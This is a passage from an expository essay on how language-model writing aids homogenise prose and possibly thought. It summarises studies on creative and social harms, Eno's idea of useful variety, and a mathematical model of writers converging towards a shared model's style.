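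Doshi and Hauser's experiment is the clearest case of harm that is creative but not social. Story ideas from GPT-4 led to stories that were individually better but more alike. Nobody deceived the raters about a relationship, and anyone who read only one story was probably better off.

Job applications show the reverse. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals written with the site's AI tool were better tailored on average than earlier ones, however long the worker had spent. Employers still learned less from them. The information employers lost had never depended on fine writing or much effort. Before language models, workers spent less than two minutes on more than three-quarters of the applications that Galdin and Silbert could time.

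Better models would reduce the creative harm but worsen the social one. If a model wrote stories as good and as varied as those of the best human writers, readers would have little to complain about in the stories themselves. But if a man used it to apologise to his sister for missing her birthday dinner, she still couldn't tell from the message what he had thought about, and better writing would make it even harder to tell.

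### Variety and useful mistakes

Many of Chiang's critics argued that people can make art with AI. Farrell replied on Programmable Mutter that the cultural worry would remain even if they were right. He also noted that some of them found AI output ugly or boring. His own concern is whether a culture keeps producing enough useful variety to change.

Farrell starts with a novel by Gene Wolfe, in which a prisoner comes from a country where people may speak only in official slogans. The prisoner tells a story by stringing 27 of them together, and his listeners can't decide whether it praises his rulers or condemns them. He conveys meaning by choosing the order of the slogans, so using stock phrases doesn't rule out intention. But Farrell thinks a culture restricted to such phrases would be much poorer.

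To explain what it would lack, Farrell turns to the musician Brian Eno, who has long composed with automatic systems. Eno's *Generating and Organising Variety in the Arts* (1976) takes the term "variety" from the cybernetician W. R. Ashby, who used it for the whole range of things a system can do. A species copes with an unpredictable future by producing offspring that differ, and the environment then favours some of them. Unlimited variety would not help, because a species also has to pass on what already works. Eno concluded that successful evolution requires getting the copy right but also "slightly wrong".

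His main example is a choral piece by Cornelius Cardew that untrained people can perform. Each singer chooses a note, holds it for one breath, then moves to a different note that someone else is singing. If twenty singers began on twenty different notes and copied one another perfectly, the number of notes would gradually fall, since nobody would add a new one. Eno took part in four performances, and the music kept far more variety than perfect copying would produce. Tone-deaf singers missed their notes, while others moved a note to a more comfortable octave or slipped into one that harmonised with it.

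People also learn to write by reading one another. A novice who tries to sound like Kafka and fails may produce something new, whereas a program that copies well adds less that is new. Farrell suspects that models make the wrong kind of mistakes, ones that tend to recur. The many lighthouse keepers in generated stories are an example.

Farrell explains the pull towards the common choice with a chess experiment. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and it played at a rating of about 1500 when they set the sampling temperature close to zero. Suppose ten such players face the same position. Six find the best move and the other four make four different blunders. A model that samples in proportion to their choices blunders 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero it always plays the move the six chose, as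 if the ten players had voted.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on less diverse games did not surpass the players they learned from. If writers relied on models so much that they all made the same mistakes, later models would gain less from combining the writers' work.

Chess also has winning moves, which stories don't. If six of ten novelists would have a lost dog come home, a vote picks that ending because it is the most common, which doesn't make it the best. One of the four rejected endings could be as good as Kafka's, in which a policeman turns his back on a lost man. Farrell is cautious about how far the chess result applies to culture, but the studies of plots support him, including those that tested newer models.

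His argument is weaker on how much variety a culture needs, which neither he nor Eno measures. Mistakes are useful only if somebody notices the good ones. AI might help by letting people who would never have finished a story try one, or it might make the good mistakes harder to find among thousands of competent submissions.

### Diversity of thought

In the opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) extend the concern from how people write to how they think. All three had worked on the study of Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts that found a narrowing range of complexity. They distinguish diversity of language, perspective and reasoning, and argue that language models reduce each.

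Their examples of diversity in language are mostly clues about the writer. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may begin to drop small words such as "the" and "are", repeat themselves and misspell. If a model corrects their emails, a daughter or a doctor may miss an early sign of the disease. The emails would be better written, so the harm is social rather than creative.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 survey questions about values and morality a thousand times. The answers varied much less than people's did and resembled those of people in Western, educated and rich societies. Telling a model to speak as a member of a particular group often produces a stereotype. When researchers asked a model for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, the response began with a statement about being unable to observe the border visually.

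Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani support their case for diversity of reasoning with work in which groups of people who approached problems differently outperformed groups made up of the most able individuals. One example of a difference in reasoning is that children from the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by habitat or by how they depend on each other, while European-American children tend to group them by species and kind. If varied approaches help groups solve problems, uniform thinking would be harmful even for people who care nothing about style. But a group benefits from a member's unusual approach only if the others can recognise a good answer.

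The paper's evidence about text is much stronger than its evidence about thought. Its best evidence that models change people's opinions is an experiment in which participants wrote about social media with an assistant set up to favour one side. Their essays and their answers to a later survey both leaned that way, so a slanted assistant can persuade people, though an ordinary chatbot might have less effect. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani also rely on the brain study of 54 essay writers, despite its weaknesses. They acknowledge that nobody has followed people for long enough to see whether their reasoning changes, so convergence in thought is plausible but not yet shown.

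### How writers drift towards a shared model

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) works out mathematically what happens to a group of writers who keep using the same model. It treats a person's style as a set of proportions. Suppose the only feature of style is sentence length. Ana likes 90 per cent of her sentences to be short and the rest long, so her style is (0.9, 0.1). Ben's is (0.1, 0.9) and the model's is (0.5, 0.5).

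Each time they write with the model, their styles change a little:

next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

Here α is how quickly a writer adapts, and λ is how far the writer goes along with the model, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If both are 0.5, Ana's share of short sentences goes from 90 per cent to 80, then 75, then 72.5, and settles at 70. A different α would change how long this takes but not where she ends up, which is the part in square brackets:

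final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Ana therefore ends at (0.7, 0.3) and Ben at (0.3, 0.7), which halves the gap between their shares of short sentences from 80 percentage points to 40.

Thejaswi and colleagues measure such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical styles and 1 bit for two styles with nothing in common. It equals the unpredictability of an equal mix of the two styles minus the average unpredictability of the two styles separately. An equal mix of Ana's and Ben's styles is half short and half long, so its unpredictability is 1 bit. Their original styles have an unpredictability of 0.47 bits each, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. Their final styles are less predictable, at 0.88 bits each, so the divergence falls to 0.12 bits.

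The same figure describes both kinds of harm, because it measures how much variety the two writers have between them and how much one sentence reveals about which of them wrote it. A friend who guessed that an unsigned short sentence came from Ana would once have been right 90 per cent of the time, but would now be right 70 per cent of the time.

Companies may also retrain a model on what its users write. If Ana and Ben follow the model equally closely, retraining can change its style but not the gap between theirs. Otherwise, the model moves towards the style of whoever follows it less. Suppose Ana has a λ of 0.9 and Ben 0.1. If the model keeps making 50 per cent of its sentences short, Ana ends up at 54 per cent and Ben at 14. If the company retrains it equally on both, the model ends up at 18 per cent, Ana at about 25 and Ben at about 11. Retraining therefore moves Ana, who follows the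 model closely, towards the style of Ben, who mostly ignores it.

Personalised models can preserve more of the difference. In the next table both writers have a λ of 0.5, and each row gives the styles they settle into.

| What Ana and Ben use | Ana's short sentences | Ben's short sentences | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| One shared model that never changes | 70% | 30% | 0.12 |
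| One shared model retrained on both | 70% | 30% | 0.12 |
| A model each, with two-thirds of the new training text from its own user | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| A model each, with all the new training text from its own user | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |

In the last row, Ana's model has learned to write exactly like her, so going along with it no longer changes her writing. It can't give her a new style either, because her preferences are fixed in the equations. Real people change how they want to write, sometimes after reading a book quite unlike anything they would have written.

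Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features of style. Diversity started at about 0.175 and fell to about 0.057 with a shared, retrained model, 0.095 when two-thirds of the feedback was personal, and 0.171 when all of it was. The writers were synthetic, with styles and values of λ drawn at random, so these figures can be used to compare ways of using AI, but not to predict how much real prose will converge. The framework covers only style and leaves out the influence of friends, editors and books.

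### Why sensible people conform too much

The equations so far say nothing about why Ana would go along with the model. In a second part of the paper, Thejaswi and colleagues let each writer choose λ by weighing three things:

- *b*, the benefit of sounding standard, for instance because a reviewer finds the text easier to read;
- *c*, the cost of departing from the style the writer prefers;
- *θ* (theta), the value the writer places on sounding different from other writers.

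If everyone has the same values, each writer does best by choosing

λ = (*b* − *θ*) ÷ (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

whereas the choice that would leave the whole group best off is

λ = (*b* − 2*θ*) ÷ (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

with λ equal to 0 whenever the top of the fraction is negative. The value of distinctiveness counts twice in the second formula because a difference between two people belongs to both. When one writer moves towards the model, the others also lose some of their contrast with her, and she has no reason to take that into account. This is an externality, like the manager's needless requests for reports.

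| *b* | *c* | *θ* | λ that writers choose | λ best for the group | Diversity at the group's best, as a multiple of what writers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

In the third row, everyone would be better off if nobody conformed, yet each person gains by conforming. No one has made a mistake or been lazy, so urging individuals to use AI more sensibly wouldn't help. They would need an agreement or rule, such as a journal policy of rewarding distinctive prose. In the first row, nobody cares about sounding different, and the writers' choices are also best for the group. Whether standardisation does harm therefore depends on the value of distinctiveness, which nobody has measured.

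That value might be higher than writers think, because these calculations leave out readers. A student who has never written for a journal may still learn from the range of voices in it. Thejaswi and colleagues show that counting such readers widens the gap between what writers choose and what is best for everyone, and that the gap can grow with the size of the audience.

However, the formulas assume that each writer differs from the model in a direction unrelated to the others. Ana and Ben differ from it in opposite directions, so for writers like them the result holds only under extra conditions. The effect can even reverse. If two novelists share an ornate style and the one closer to the model moves closer still, the other stands out more and gains.

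The measure of distinctiveness is also debatable. Thejaswi and colleagues conclude that refusing to use AI doesn't protect a writer's distinctiveness, because everyone else's move towards the model brings them closer to her on average. But a columnist with an odd style may be easier to notice once all her rivals sound alike. Average distance doesn't capture this advantage of being rare, which Powell had in mind when he urged students to develop a voice early. If rarity is an advantage, some writers would have more reason to resist as others conform, and variety would not fall as far as the formulas suggest.

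### The case for standard prose

Some writing is better when it is uniform. A nurse who takes over a ward at night may have to read twenty handover notes in a few minutes, and she wants the allergies in the same place in each. Her colleagues' individual voices don't help her. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that promoting a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

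Prejudice complicates the complaint that AI removes clues about who wrote a text. The habits of phrasing that let a daughter recognise her father's emails may also let an employer guess that an applicant grew up abroad. If a model removes those habits, the daughter loses a way to recognise her father's writing, but the applicant may get an interview. People who object to losing these clues have often never been hurt by them.

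AI help can also narrow the gap between strong and weak writers, as it did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and perhaps the gap between native and non-native writers. Farrell grants that models can make people moderately competent. A commenter on his post said that AI had made it easy to achieve mediocrity, and meant this literally, since he could now write simple programs that had once required training. Mediocre prose is likewise an improvement for someone whose letters used to go unanswered.

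But some people give up more than others for the same polish, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian and American participants. College admissions are a similar case. In the 2025 preprint of *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite research that found generated application essays disproportionately resembled those of affluent students. A poorer applicant who uses a model may overcome a disadvantage, but she may also lose the details that would have shown the college what her life had been like.

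Standard prose is also much older than chatbots. Newspapers have style guides, offices have form letters, and schools teach the five-paragraph essay. Broadcasting spread the same phrases across whole countries. Thejaswi and colleagues' first equation would describe a newspaper's style guide just as well, with λ measuring how closely reporters follow it. If AI is different, it must be in how much of a text it determines, how many people share it and how closely they follow it.

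A language model probably decides more of a text than earlier standardising influences did. A style guide gives a reporter the spelling of a minister's name but leaves her to find the story, while a model can supply the story's angle, order and sentences. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani make a similar comparison with schools, books and search engines. People who learn a way of reasoning from a book have to apply it themselves, and usually change it as they do, whereas a model can produce the finished argument for them. Television standardised mainly what people heard, and viewers still wrote their own letters.

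Newspapers also differed from one another because each had its own style guide. People who choose different chatbots get much the same plots, and a few companies' models now write for hundreds of millions of people. Both are good reasons to expect a larger effect than earlier standards had, but nobody has compared the effects using a common measure, for example by testing how much a new style guide reduced the variety in a newspaper's prose.

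### Who gains and who loses

The same person can gain on one view and lose on the other.

| Person | Judged by the works | Judged by dealings between people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or second-language writer | Gains, because each text is better | Gains where readers were prejudiced, but loses where they distrust polish |
| Strong writer with an unusual style | Gains little, and may profit from being rare | Loses a way to show skill or care |
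| Person who reads one text | Gains if the text is better | Loses if it matters that somebody meant it |
| Editor or employer who reads hundreds | Loses variety | Loses clues for choosing between people |
| AI company | Gains customers who want better text | Gains from the senders and bears little of the recipients' loss |

Editors and employers lose on both views, which may be why they have reacted most strongly, by capping submissions and relying more on work histories. The weak writer's gain is less secure than it looks, because a fluent letter gives her no advantage over rivals once their letters are fluent too. She keeps the benefit only when her aim is to be understood, as it was for the tenant with the broken boiler.
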